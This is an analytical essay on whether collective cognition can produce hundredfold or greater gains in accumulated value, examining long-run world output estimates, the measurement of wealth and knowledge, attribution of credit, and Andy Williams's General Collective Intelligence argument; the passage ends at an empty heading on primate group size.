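# Can collective cognition produce multi-order-of-magnitude gains in accumulated value?

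## The claim and what it would take to be true

Groups of people can do things that none of their members could do alone, and they can pass the results on to others. A few writers make the much stronger claim that joining minds together, with suitable tools and organisation, can increase the wealth or knowledge people have built up by several powers of ten. The weaker versions of this claim concern the past and are close to common sense. The strongest version is the prediction that some new form of organisation will multiply what humanity has accumulated by a hundred or more.

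Suppose a town of 1,000 people has houses, tools and savings worth $50 million, or $50,000 per person. A hundredfold gain, at unchanged prices, brings the total to $5 billion. If the population is still 1,000, that is $5 million per person. If the population has grown to 100,000, wealth per person is still $50,000, so a hundredfold gain in total value doesn't necessarily make anyone richer.

### Terms

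Collective cognition is the remembering, reasoning and deciding that a group does with its tools, where the result depends on the connections between members. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes a simple case, in which a school of fish can sense a temperature gradient although no single fish can. Each fish adjusts its movement to that of its neighbours, and these adjustments together produce the movement of the school. Prices in a prediction market, where people bet on future events, similarly combine what many separate traders know.

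The statistician Cosma Shalizi took the phrase "collective cognition" from Philip Agre, who could not remember where he had got it. In his online notebook *Collective Cognition* (2002), Shalizi complains that James Surowiecki's popular book *The Wisdom of Crowds* offers essentially one account of how collective cognition could work, in which many independent guesses scatter around the true answer and their average lands close to it. Science and democracy do not fit that account well, since both depend heavily on people responding to one another. So a limit on what averaging can achieve would not necessarily be a limit on collective cognition.

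Accumulated value is a lasting stock of wealth or usable knowledge that people can add to. It includes bridges and proved theorems. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the books in a library, while a flow is an amount per period, such as the books the library buys in a year.

The two can grow by very different factors. Suppose a library buys 1,000 books a year and loses 1 percent of its holdings a year to damage and theft. It will level off at 100,000 books, because at that size it loses as many as it buys. In general, with a constant flow *F* and a yearly loss rate *d*, the stock settles at *F*/*d*. To hold 10 million books, the library could buy a hundred times as many, cut its loss rate to a hundredth, or buy ten times as many and cut its loss rate to a tenth. Cutting the loss rate alone is slow, though. At 1,000 books a year, a library that started empty would need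 10,000 years to reach 10 million even if it never lost a book. Better memory raises the limit on what a group can accumulate, but the group still has to add enough to reach it.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a firm that grows from 30 employees to 300 has grown by one order of magnitude. A multi-order-of-magnitude gain is a factor of one hundred or more, which takes more than six doublings.

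### Three claims that are easy to run together

The historical claim is that groups have already produced gains of this size. Testing it requires estimates of total wealth, production or knowledge at dates far apart, and a reason to credit the difference to groups. Finding that reason is harder than it looks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for one, would give the credit to the human brain. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), he traced both complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical and economic advances to the brain, and suggested that brain power is the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. In his 2014 book of the same title, he pointed to the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as a sign that people owe much of their success to having better brains than other animals, rather than to belonging to some giant collective.

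That evidence bears on the gap between humans and other animals. It is much less relevant to the gap between a hunter-gatherer band and an industrial city, whose residents have much the same brains as the band's members. A band is also a group, whose members learned skills from their elders. The clearest evidence for the historical claim would compare people of equal ability in groups that differ in size or in how their members are connected. Historical comparisons are mostly between one date and another, when many other things changed too.

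The per-person claim is that the gain is still multiple orders of magnitude after dividing by the number of people. For wealth, we can in principle test this by dividing the total by the population at both dates. Knowledge is harder to divide this way because a thousand readers can each use the whole of one library. It is more sensible to ask how much knowledge each person can draw on and how much each researcher adds.

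Totals and per-person figures can diverge widely. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter reported counting important advances in science and technology from four different lists. By this count, advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the total number of recognised advances did not depend on how many scientists there were. If this is right, knowledge kept accumulating, but a vast increase in researchers did not raise the rate of discovery.

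The commenter had not published the data, and others in the discussion disputed the interpretation. One of them, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), said that the simple experiments ran out and each further result required a much harder one. They also observed that people pick the top discoveries of each period relative to that period, which could by itself keep the count steady. They doubted that science on the scale of the 1700s could sustain today's progress, and that doubt seems right. The count is weak evidence that extra scientists achieve nothing, but it is a good reason not to infer a gain per person from a gain in the number of people at work.

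The forward claim is that a new way of organising groups could produce another gain of a hundredfold or more. The comparison with ordinary growth matters even more here, because anything that grows by 2 percent a year multiplies a hundredfold in about 233 years without any new form of organisation. The new way of organising therefore has to produce more growth than would have happened anyway, or reach the same level much sooner.

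Experiments could supply part of the evidence. A researcher would give two sets of similar people the same tasks, time and equipment, organise only one set in the new way, and compare their output. But most such experiments measure a flow over an hour or a few weeks. To support the forward claim, any advantage would also have to hold up in larger groups, carry over to many kinds of work and leave behind results that others could build on. Yang and Sandberg, who are optimistic about the potential of better groups, concede that research does not yet offer recipes for building a good human collective.

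The historical claim can be true while the forward claim is false. Past gains are some evidence for the forward claim because they show that growth on this scale was once possible, but they do not show that anyone has found a method for producing the next such gain.

### Where the idea comes from

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the forward claim an early and unusually practical form. He later recalled resolving in 1951 to improve mankind's ability to deal with problems that were over-taxing "our collective capability". He pictured people working together at visual displays connected to computers.

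In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) described how this might work. He observed that people tackle complex problems by breaking them into steps small enough for a human mind, using means that their culture supplies. He sorted these means into artifacts (physical objects, including those for handling symbols), language, methodology (the procedures by which people organise their work) and training. Someone raised in a society without cars or telephones has the same senses and mental powers as anyone else, but cannot drive through traffic or arrange a meeting by telephone, because their culture supplied different means.

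Engelbart concluded from this that intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness in his day, which is almost the opposite of Bostrom's view that the brain is the main limit. An improvement in one of the means could set off improvements in the others, and he saw no particular reason not to expect gains comparable to those in personal travel "since horseback and sailboat days". He put no number on the comparison, but if it refers to speed, going from a rider at 5 or 10 miles an hour to a jet airliner at 550 is a gain of roughly 50 to 100 times, or close to two orders of magnitude. However, the gain would be in each person's effectiveness, which is a flow rather than accumulated value.

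He describes group work in a section written as fiction. A character named Joe demonstrates a computer system in which several people work on the same linked notes and arguments. Two of them can copy a part, rework it separately and merge their versions. Anyone can attach an objection to the exact point they dispute. Specialists keep their own vocabularies, and the computer substitutes one set of definitions for the other. Joe reports that three people working this way are more than three times as effective as one person with the same equipment, and "perhaps ten times as effective" as three similar people without it.

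Both teams have three members, so that is a tenfold gain, or one order of magnitude, both in total and per person. Nobody measured it. Joe's figures also don't show how much of the gain comes from working as a group. "More than three times" one equipped person could mean only slightly more than three such people would produce separately, in which case most of the gain would come from the equipment. Joe expects the effect on groups to be larger than the effect on individuals.

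Engelbart thought modest gains might become large ones if people pursued the quickest gains first and used the added effectiveness to pursue the next. He suggested starting with a prototype for computer programmers, presumably because better programmers could then build a better system. If the first round produced a tenfold gain and the second was as productive, the total gain would be a hundredfold. The whole proposal depends on later rounds being as productive as the first, and a designer's description of a system is not enough to show whether they would be.

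Bostrom's book named the idea collective superintelligence and defined it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom distinguished it from a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, and from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Adding minds or organising them better can improve a collective, and it does best on tasks that its members can split up and work on in parallel.

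The threshold in this definition depends on the period used for comparison. Bostrom set it relative to the early twenty-first century, but remarked that by the standard of the Pleistocene (the epoch of ice ages that ended nearly 12,000 years ago), humanity's present collective intelligence could count as approaching superintelligence. Collective superintelligence is therefore a version of the historical claim if measured from the Pleistocene, and of the forward claim if measured from today. Accepting one claim does not by itself justify accepting the other.

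It is less clear how much adding more minds would help. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person working at ten times normal speed, who would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they had some clever way of complementing each other. The post also reports finding little on how much more intelligent human systems become as people join them, although researchers have studied how team size, city size and scientific collaboration affect productivity.

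Companies and governments have long had more combined problem-solving ability than any single person. They have strong reasons to use it to improve themselves, and many try. If better organisation readily led to still better organisation, we would expect some of them to be ahead of the rest by a factor of a hundred, but none has obviously achieved this by that route. This is some evidence against a sudden gain from organisation alone. It doesn't rule out a better method, particularly one that needs tools nobody had before, but it suggests that such a method is not obvious.

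Andy Williams, of the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi, makes the strongest version of the forward claim. His *General Collective Intelligence and the Transition to Collective Super-Intelligence* defines General Collective Intelligence (GCI) as a platform that combines individuals into a single collective cognition, which may be vastly more intelligent than any of them. His forum post *Are All Existential Risks Equivalent to a Lack of General Collective Intelligence?* connects GCI to the accumulation of value. Williams argues that money lets people store and exchange a surplus by representing it in abstract form. GCI would similarly let groups assign a value to the ability to generalise a process and reuse it elsewhere, and then exchange that value. His example is a system that could show people how cooperation in making better mobile phones might benefit cooperation in gardening. Williams claims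 that value could then accumulate at "many orders of magnitude higher still".

Williams bases much of this on an analogy with the arrival of human intelligence. Even if one grants the analogy, the post does not specify how many orders of magnitude, over what period, or compared with what. The meaning of value also shifts from economic wealth to impact on any problem. These can differ, since a vaccine may save millions of lives and add little to measured wealth, while a rise in land prices adds to measured wealth without saving lives. The post contains no measurements, but it refers to an experiment that Williams planned to begin with the few functions of GCI that one person can run alone, using the results to recruit a larger group for the next stage. This is close to Engelbart's strategy of building on the quickest gains, and it also depends on the early rounds succeeding. *Defining and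 Quantifying an Exponential Increase in General Problem-Solving Ability Within Groups*, another preprint by Williams, addresses the size of the effect, starting from a model of cognition.

### What could carry a gain

A gain of a hundredfold has to come about through some particular process, and there are five main candidates.

- People can combine their judgements, so that errors cancel or one member's insight corrects another's mistake.
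- They can divide work among specialists, who each become better at a narrow task than a generalist would be.
- They can keep knowledge and build on it across generations, so that nobody has to start again from what one person can discover in a lifetime.
- More minds can produce more ideas, and since an idea is non-rival (any number of people can use it at once without using it up), each new one can raise the output of everybody.
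- AI agents can join the group, which adds members much faster than a human population can grow.

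## How accumulated value is measured, and how much it has grown

There are no records of what humanity owned at the end of the last ice age, so economists who want a very long record mostly use gross world product, the value of all the goods and services people produce in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. It is an imperfect proxy for accumulated value because it measures what people produce each year rather than what they have accumulated, but estimates of it go back more than 12,000 years.

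### Output since the end of the ice age

Gross world product is the number of people times output per person. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) gives a population of about 4 million in 10,000 BCE and about 8 billion now, a roughly 2,000-fold increase. Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025) reports a projected output per person of 25,955 international dollars for 2025, based on International Monetary Fund data. An international dollar buys anywhere what one US dollar buys in the United States, so a haircut in Lagos counts for as much as one in New York, even though it costs less. At market exchange rates, the same output per person is $14,554.

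The present-day figures are accurate to within a few percent, but the early ones are much less so. For 2024, FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for World*, which uses World Bank data, lists $13,631 per person at market exchange rates, and the IMF lists $13,920.

Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* goes back to the year 1 by joining three sources. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 on. Earlier values are extrapolated back from the 1990 figure, using growth rates from the Maddison Project (a database that continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison) as far as 1820, and from Maddison's own final database before that. The result depends partly on the benchmark, the year whose prices statisticians use to compare incomes between countries. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine three ways of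 choosing the benchmark and the biases of each.

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, went back much further by inferring income from population growth. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when output per person was higher. Each extra $1,165 per person (in 1990 international dollars, like all his figures) was associated with population growth that was one percentage point a year faster. De Long assumed that the same relationship held before 1820, and used population estimates for each date to calculate the growth rate and the income per person it implied.

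De Long's early income figures are therefore population growth rates converted into dollars, with no evidence from wages, harvests or skeletons. In his series, for example, output per person falls by about a quarter between 1000 and 1250 only because his population estimates stop growing. Maddison preferred to assume instead that everyone lived near subsistence before 1500. This raises the estimate of output per person in 10,000 BCE by about a quarter, a small difference over such a long period.

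The population estimates are also uncertain. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reviewed six datasets and found that all rest on educated guesses. Researchers mostly make small changes to earlier estimates, many of which are themselves based on still earlier ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied figures for several later datasets, based part of their estimate for the time before 10,000 BCE on the density of present-day gorilla populations. De Long gave a similar warning about his own sources, and noted that one author's estimate for around 5000 BCE is about eight times higher than the others. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) pointed out that De Long relied on speculation from 1960 for dates before 10,000 BCE.

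Book and Sword's blog post *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* objects that nobody has the data to calculate world output per person in ancient times, and that comparing dates thousands of years apart hides the famines, wars and good years in between. Both points seem right, and they would make it impossible to support a claim that incomes rose by 20 percent between two ancient dates. But a claim about growth by powers of ten can hold even if the estimates contain much larger errors.

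### The gain in powers of ten

De Long published his series both with and without an adjustment for new kinds of goods. Newberry considers the unadjusted version the most accurate available. It puts output per person at $344 in 10,000 BCE and $6,103 in 2000, and gives the following gains.

| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1800 | 225 times | 2.1 times | 470 times |
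| 1800 to 2000 | 7 times | 8.5 times | 59 times |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 1,570 times | 18 times | 28,000 times |

To bring this up to date, the $344 has to be in today's money. US prices have somewhat more than doubled since 1990, so it becomes about $800, and output per person has grown about 32 times. This is approximate, because it compares figures that rest on different benchmarks. When factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add:

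log₁₀(2,000) + log₁₀(32) ≈ 3.3 + 1.5 = 4.8

Total output has therefore grown about 64,000 times, from roughly $3 billion a year to a little over $200 trillion. Population growth accounts for more than two thirds of this increase when measured in orders of magnitude.

Growth has been very uneven over time. Until 1800 almost all of it was in the number of people, and since then output per person has contributed slightly more than population. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), a summary from the Groningen research centre that hosts the database, similarly reports pockets of growth before 1820 but a general acceleration only afterwards. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) treats the whole record as a succession of growth modes, each with its own roughly steady doubling time.

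The historical claim holds by a wide margin for total output. The gain would fall below a hundredfold only if output in 10,000 BCE were more than 600 times De Long's estimate, and even an eightfold error in the population figure would be far too small to make that difference. Whether groups caused the gain is a separate question.

The per-person claim falls short by a factor of about three. A better estimate of early incomes probably wouldn't close this gap, because that would require people in 10,000 BCE to have lived on a third of the estimated income, which is already close to subsistence. Residents of the richest countries, however, have had roughly a hundredfold gain at standard prices. Output per person in the United States, for example, is above $80,000, about a hundred times the figure for 10,000 BCE.

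Ordinary growth may be enough to bring the average person a hundredfold gain. World output per person grew by 1.9 percent in real terms between 2023 and 2024, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*. At that rate, a 32-fold gain becomes a hundredfold gain in about 60 years.

### From output to wealth

Wealth could have grown by a different factor from output. In rich countries, what people own is usually worth several years of national income. If the world's wealth is worth four or five years of its income, it now totals about $480 trillion to $600 trillion at market exchange rates, or $60,000 to $75,000 per person. This estimate is rough but unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

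The figure for 10,000 BCE depends on what one counts. A band that moves camp every few weeks can own little more than it can carry. Suppose its tools, clothing and shelters were worth a tenth of a year's output. The ratio of wealth to output has then risen 40 to 50 times and output per person 32 times, so wealth per person has grown well over a thousandfold. The tenth is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because a rise in the ratio of a little more than threefold is enough for wealth per person to have grown a hundredfold. If accumulated value means things that people have made, the per-person claim is probably true.

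The case for large growth in accumulated value looks much weaker if land, forests and wild animals count as wealth. Today's figures include land, often as a large part of the total. Four million foragers shared the soil, timber and game of almost the whole planet, but had no market to price them. They were extremely rich in natural resources per person, and most of the growth since then has reduced each person's share.

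Yearly output has the same gap. The World Bank's definition, which Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) reproduces, makes no deduction for wear on buildings and machines or for the depletion of natural resources. Suppose a country fells a forest that was worth $1 billion standing and sells the timber for $1.2 billion. This adds as much as $1.2 billion to measured output, although the country is at most $200 million richer. Measured output can therefore rise for a long time while people use up part of their wealth.

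### New goods and the price of light

Changing prices also make it hard to compare output in 1800 with output today. Statisticians have to remove the effect of those changes, but most of what people now buy did not exist in 1800. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest private person in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a course of antibiotics would now very likely cure, but he could not have bought one at any price.

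Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, avoided this problem by tracking a service instead of a product. He chose artificial light because a given amount of illumination is the same whether it comes from a fire or a bulb. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, by Tim Harford, describes how Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood in front of a light meter, then did the same with sesame oil in a Roman lamp.

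Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood would produce 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a modern bulb gives off in 54 minutes. By 1900, the pay for 60 hours of work bought ten days of continuous light from a bulb a hundred times as bright as a candle. By 1990 it bought ten years, and soon afterwards, with compact fluorescent bulbs, 52 years. The increase from 54 minutes to 52 years means that one person can get about 500,000 times as much light for an hour's work, a gain of 5.7 orders of magnitude. Better lamps explain only some of this gain. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives Nordhaus's figures as 0.06 lumens per watt for a sesame-oil lamp and 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb, an increase of about 1,100 times. Much of the rest comes from the far greater amount of energy that an hour's work now buys.

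Ordinary price indexes miss most of the fall in the price of light. Statisticians follow the price of candles, then kerosene, then bulbs. When a new product replaces an old one, they have often counted only the new product's later price changes, so the index leaves out the saving that made people switch. Nordhaus calculated that traditional indexes overstate the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, and therefore understate the growth in output of light by the same factor.

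People spend so little on light that a thousandfold error in its price has only a small effect on estimates of growth in the whole economy. If people always spend a share *s* of their income on a good, and its price falls by a factor of *P*, their real income rises by a factor of *P*ˢ. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) applies this reasoning to light, using a price fall of about 162,000-fold since Babylon and a spending share of 0.72 percent. The post concludes that we are 90 percent richer than we would be with Babylonian lighting. That looks like a misplaced decimal point, since 162,000 to the power of 0.0072 is about 1.09, a gain of 9 percent. By the same formula, a thousandfold error in the price of light means that standard figures understate the growth of real income since 1800 by only about 5 percent.

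The size of the understatement depends on how many other goods are like light. If goods with a thousandfold error made up a third of all spending, standard figures would understate growth tenfold, and the true gain per person would be over 300-fold rather than 32-fold. If they made up 5 percent, the true gain would be about 45-fold. Light is a favourable case, and there are plenty of unfavourable ones, such as haircuts, which a barber today probably doesn't give much faster than a Roman barber did.

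De Long's adjustment for new goods falls between these possibilities. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, which suggests that there are now about four times as many kinds. In some models of growth, the correct measure of real output is purchasing power times the number of kinds of goods available, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by four. He admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary, but defended it by saying that he would be extremely unhappy if he could spend his present income only on things that people already made before 1800, a restriction that the standard figures do not count as a loss.

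With the fourfold adjustment, income per person has grown about 128-fold since 10,000 BCE, and total output about 256,000-fold, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. Whether the average person's income has grown a hundredfold therefore depends on the value of new goods, and the best available estimate of that value is close to a guess.

Free goods are missing from the accounts for a simpler reason: they have no price. A family that reads Wikipedia instead of buying printed encyclopedias has more to read but adds less to measured output. Unpaid work and leisure are missing too. The economist Ormerod recounts that in 1972 Nordhaus and James Tobin built a measure of economic welfare that included the value of both, and it made people look better off than output alone did. But including them raises the estimate of welfare at every date, even the early ones. If foragers had a lot of free time, counting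 leisure could make the growth since then look smaller.

### Counting knowledge

Counting papers or patents avoids relying on prices, which handle new and free things badly, but it measures only volume. A paper that nobody ever uses adds as much to the total as the paper on the structure of DNA did. If a university rewards its staff for each publication, they can split one result into three papers, which triples the count without adding knowledge. Patent counts depend on law and strategy as well as on invention. A company may file fifty patents around one device to keep competitors away, while a mathematician who proves a useful theorem files none.

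Neither a count of papers nor a count of important advances measures the worth of what people know, and the two can give opposite impressions of how much it has grown. A count of papers published between 1800 and 2000 would show enormous growth, but the reading group's unpublished tally of major advances does not.

Nordhaus's method suggests a better approach, measuring what people can do with an hour of work that they could not do before. This works well for light and might work for calculating or sending a message. But the results differ by task, and combining them into one figure requires deciding how much each task matters. Prices are one way to decide that, but using them brings back the problem of new goods.

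### Dividing the credit

When two inputs are both essential, the whole product can be credited to either one, and its size doesn't show what each contributed. Suppose a safe holds $1,000 and opens only with two keys, one belonging to Ann and the other to Ben. Ann's key seems to be worth $1,000, because without it they get nothing. The same is true of Ben's key, so together the keys would be worth twice what is in the safe.

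Much of the disagreement about collective cognition consists of people crediting different causes with most of the same wealth. One person might credit human intelligence with all the wealth on earth, because no other animal has accumulated any. Another could credit language with nearly all of it, because people without language could hardly have built a city. Both may be right about what would happen without the cause they name. According to the Equitable Growth post, when economists attribute 90 percent of growth to one cause, the other causes aren't limited to the remaining 10 percent, because a great many causes of the rise from near-starvation to modern prosperity each account for 90 percent of it.

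The increases in population and output per person, 3.3 and 1.5, add up to the total. This split shows how much each factor rose but doesn't explain why. The two factors are not separate causes, because higher output fed more people, and more people may have raised output.

It is more useful to ask what happens when one input changes and the other stays the same. If Ann makes a second copy of her key, she and Ben get exactly as much as before. Similarly, human brains can be essential to everything we have accumulated even if better brains would add little in a badly organised society. Organisation can also be essential even if improving it would add little without better brains. Only this kind of comparison matters for the forward claim, because nobody is proposing to remove either brains or organisation.

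The Nobel-winning economist Herbert Simon estimated, in a reply to Philippe Van Parijs's case for a universal basic income, that social capital produces at least about 90 percent of income in wealthy societies like the United States. By social capital he meant mainly stored knowledge, including technology and the skills of organising and governing, but also membership in a society and access to its networks. He based the figure on a comparison of incomes in the poorest and richest nations. He thought the gap was far too large to come from laziness, and attributed it to differences in resources per person, above all in social capital.

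If 90 percent of an income comes from this shared inheritance, the inheritance multiplies income by ten, or one order of magnitude per person, compared with what similar people earn in the poorest countries. Simon used the 90 percent figure to argue that a flat tax of the same rate would return the wealth to its real owners. He then suggested a 70 percent tax, which would leave people with 30 percent of their income, about three times what he guessed they had earned themselves.

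The estimate is informative but crude. It is too low in one respect, because people in the poorest countries also use inherited knowledge to farm, speak and trade, so their incomes exceed what a person could produce without any. But it is probably too high in another, because rich countries also have more machines, better roads and healthier workers, and Simon's comparison doesn't separate these from social capital. Stored knowledge may have helped produce these advantages, but people also had to save and work to build them, so they can't be credited to knowledge alone. A cleaner test would be to follow people who move from a poor country to a rich one and see how much more they earn with the same skills.

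Simon's tenfold gain also comes from having a large inheritance instead of a small one, so it doesn't show how much a country that already has the large one could gain by organising itself differently.

### Money and welfare

Even a perfect measure of wealth would not measure how well people live. A common assumption is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling someone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing at $1,000 as at $50,000. A hundredfold increase in income is then equivalent to about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100). The world's 32-fold gain in output per person is five doublings, and De Long's adjustment for new goods adds two more.

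If each doubling of income adds 0.4 points to people's satisfaction with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, a hundredfold gain in income would add about 2.7 points. This could be the difference between a miserable life and a fairly good one, but it is not a hundredfold improvement in satisfaction, which is possible on this scale only for someone who starts at 0.1 or below.

Who receives the money also matters a great deal. An extra $800 a year doubles the income of a person who lives on $800. For a person with an income of $80,000, it is a 1 percent rise, which adds about a seventieth as much welfare on the same assumption. A new form of organisation could multiply total wealth a hundredfold and do little for welfare if most of the gain went to people who were already rich.

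The logarithm applies to each person's income, not to the world's total, which makes population growth hard to value. Someone who adds up welfare across everyone alive would count 2,000 times as many people, each with a life worth living, as a gain of at least three orders of magnitude, even if none of them is better off. Someone who cares only about average welfare would give the extra people no weight and count only the five doublings, or perhaps seven.

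## What the evolution of cognition can and cannot show

Andy Williams's prediction that General Collective Intelligence (GCI) would multiply accumulated value by many orders of magnitude relies on a precedent. Our distant ancestors were animals that owned nothing, and we now own hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of things. If a change in cognition made that possible, a further change might do something similar. The argument has five steps:

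1. Other animals can produce a surplus, but only humans have enough capacity for abstraction to turn it into something they can store and exchange, such as money.
2. This removed the barriers to accumulation, so humans accumulated orders of magnitude more value than any other animal.
3. Human intelligence is therefore worth at least as much as all existing wealth.
4. Unless groups organise themselves in a fundamentally new way, there is a limit to how complex a problem they can solve and how far they can extend cooperation.
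5. A system that could abstract one level further would overcome this limit and let people accumulate many orders of magnitude more.

The first step is only partly right. Squirrels bury nuts and bees store honey, but a squirrel can't trade its nuts for a claim on next year's acorns. With money, a fisherman can sell a catch that would rot within days and keep the proceeds for years. But people have had roughly modern brains for something like 300,000 years, while the oldest coins are about 2,600 years old and payment in weighed silver goes back only about 5,000. People therefore lived without money for about 98 percent of their history, despite having the intelligence that supposedly produced it. They presumably also needed settled communities, a surplus worth trading and many strangers to trade with. This supports the idea that organisation matters, but it weakens the analogy, because money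 then looks like an invention that suited certain conditions rather than a result of a new kind of mind.

Money also isn't wealth itself. If a government doubled every bank balance overnight, the number of houses would stay the same. Money makes it easier to trade, specialise and lend, but people still have to build the houses.

The third step has the attribution problem, since by the same reasoning opposable thumbs would be worth several hundred trillion dollars. The fourth step is broadly plausible, since every group has limits, but Williams derives it from his own model of cognition rather than from observations of groups that reached the limit.

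We can partly check the fifth step, because people have already added levels of abstraction above money. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and an option is a right to buy or sell the share. The face value of the world's derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) is more than $600 trillion, several times a year's world output. But one party's gain on such a contract is the other's loss, so derivatives don't directly add to total wealth. They can help an airline plan by fixing its fuel price, but they haven't made the world a hundred times richer. A further level of abstraction therefore doesn't guarantee a gain of any particular size, though this doesn't refute Williams, who has in mind reusable reasoning rather than financial claims.

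### The phase change from animals to humans

Williams calls the arrival of human intelligence a phase change, the physics term for changes like water turning into steam. In his model, thinking is movement through a "conceptual space", and intelligence is the volume of this space that a mind can navigate per unit of time. Solving a problem means finding a path from one concept to another.

When a mind generalises, each concept covers a larger region. For example, a child who learns why the heavier person has to sit nearer the middle of a seesaw can apply the same reasoning to a wheelbarrow. At some point a single concept becomes general enough to contain both the start and the end of a problem, and the number of possible reasoning paths then increases exponentially. Williams thinks that humans passed this point and that groups could pass an equivalent one if every member could reuse every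 other member's reasoning. That would be GCI, and second-order, third-order and higher GCIs could follow.

The number of paths is a poor measure of problem-solving ability, though. If a mind can move from any concept to any other, 10 concepts give 100,000 possible sequences of five, and 100 concepts give 10 billion. Almost all of them are useless. A chess player who considers every legal move will probably lose to a grandmaster who considers three. Extra paths are valuable only to a mind that can find the good ones, and the search gets harder as the number of paths grows.

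A different problem with the volume measure is that it makes enormous gains too easy to obtain. Williams compares a computer program to a narrow rod in conceptual space. Making the computer a billion times faster makes the rod a billion times longer but no wider, while general intelligence extends in every direction. This is a reasonable picture of generality, but small gains in many directions multiply. If a group is 10 percent better than its members in each of 100 independent directions, it can navigate a volume about 14,000 (1.1¹⁰⁰) times as large. This is a gain of four orders of magnitude in Williams's measure of intelligence, yet the group is only 10 percent better at any particular kind of task. If the value it produces depends on how well it performs those tasks, its output might rise by about 10 percent.

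A phase change should also be fairly abrupt, as when a little more heat turns water at 99°C into steam. But toolmaking goes back more than two million years, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago, long after brains had reached their modern size. There could still have been a threshold somewhere in this period, but nobody has measured the conceptual space of an early human, so we can't tell whether its volume suddenly jumped.

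Williams accepts that it may be impossible to prove the case for GCI to any individual, because the proof might be too broad or complex for a human mind. People might therefore need GCI to understand why they need it. He cites conceptual case studies that suggest such a development programme could have up to 750 times as much impact per dollar. No organisation has launched or even assessed one, which he interprets as a sign that existing groups can't reason well enough together. A simpler explanation is that the 750-fold figure has never been demonstrated and funders receive many proposals. The small demonstrations he plans to begin with would be much better evidence than this inaction if they succeeded.

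### Major transitions

A single precedent is a weak basis for predicting a second jump, but evolutionary biologists have proposed several. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes eight changes, from the first groups of replicating molecules to human societies with language. In many of them, units that once reproduced independently could then reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live outside a cell. Other transitions changed how organisms pass on information, and language is the most recent of these.

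This list is good evidence that combining simpler units can produce something new and has done so repeatedly, but it is very weak evidence of how large the gain is. Bacteria went through few of these transitions, and they still outweigh all the animals on earth many times over. Multicellular life evolved at least two dozen times by common estimates, but most of the resulting lineages are fairly simple, and only one led to animals. A transition picked at random would probably not be spectacular.

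The transitions also show how hard it is to keep a larger whole together. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes and mostly can't leave descendants except through its eggs or sperm, so they have little to gain from competing with one another. Even so, some become cancerous. People in a company or a country are much less closely related and have much more to gain from pursuing their own interests.

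In 2021, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argued that humans are now undergoing a transition of this kind. They say culture is replacing genes as the main way people inherit adaptations, and cultural groups are becoming more important than genetic individuals. For instance, people survive Arctic winters because someone taught them to sew warm clothing, not because they evolved fur. Culture can change several times within one lifetime, while a genetic change takes many generations to spread.

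The argument seems right that culture is growing in importance, but it is less clear what the new individual would be. Someone can belong to a family, a firm, a church and a country at once, and can leave three of them and still have children. Even a complete transition would mean only that people had come to depend on their groups, without necessarily making those groups a hundred times richer.

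Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the idea of major transitions to intelligence. They argue that each earlier jump came from a new social unit of cognition rather than from better individual hardware. Their examples are primate groups, human language (which let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to reconstruct all of it) and the institutions of writing, law and bureaucracy. They describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the whole economy, and conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They expect the next jump to come from societies of people and AI agents.

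The scribe is a better precedent than the one Williams uses, because foragers already had much the same brains as the people of the first cities. But the essay is short, doesn't estimate how much any of the jumps added, and gives no rule for deciding what counts as a new unit. The grain office doesn't count as one by Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's test, since a scribe could leave it and have children. The system might also have had a better memory than the scribe without being more intelligent in any other way.

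A looser definition of "collective" makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, hold that all intelligences are collectives, because even a brain is an arrangement of neurons that aren't individually intelligent. If so, a better brain is also a better-organised collective, and predicting that the next jump will be collective rules nothing out. The prediction needs the narrower claim that new connections between people can achieve what would otherwise require better brains.

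### Group size and primate brains

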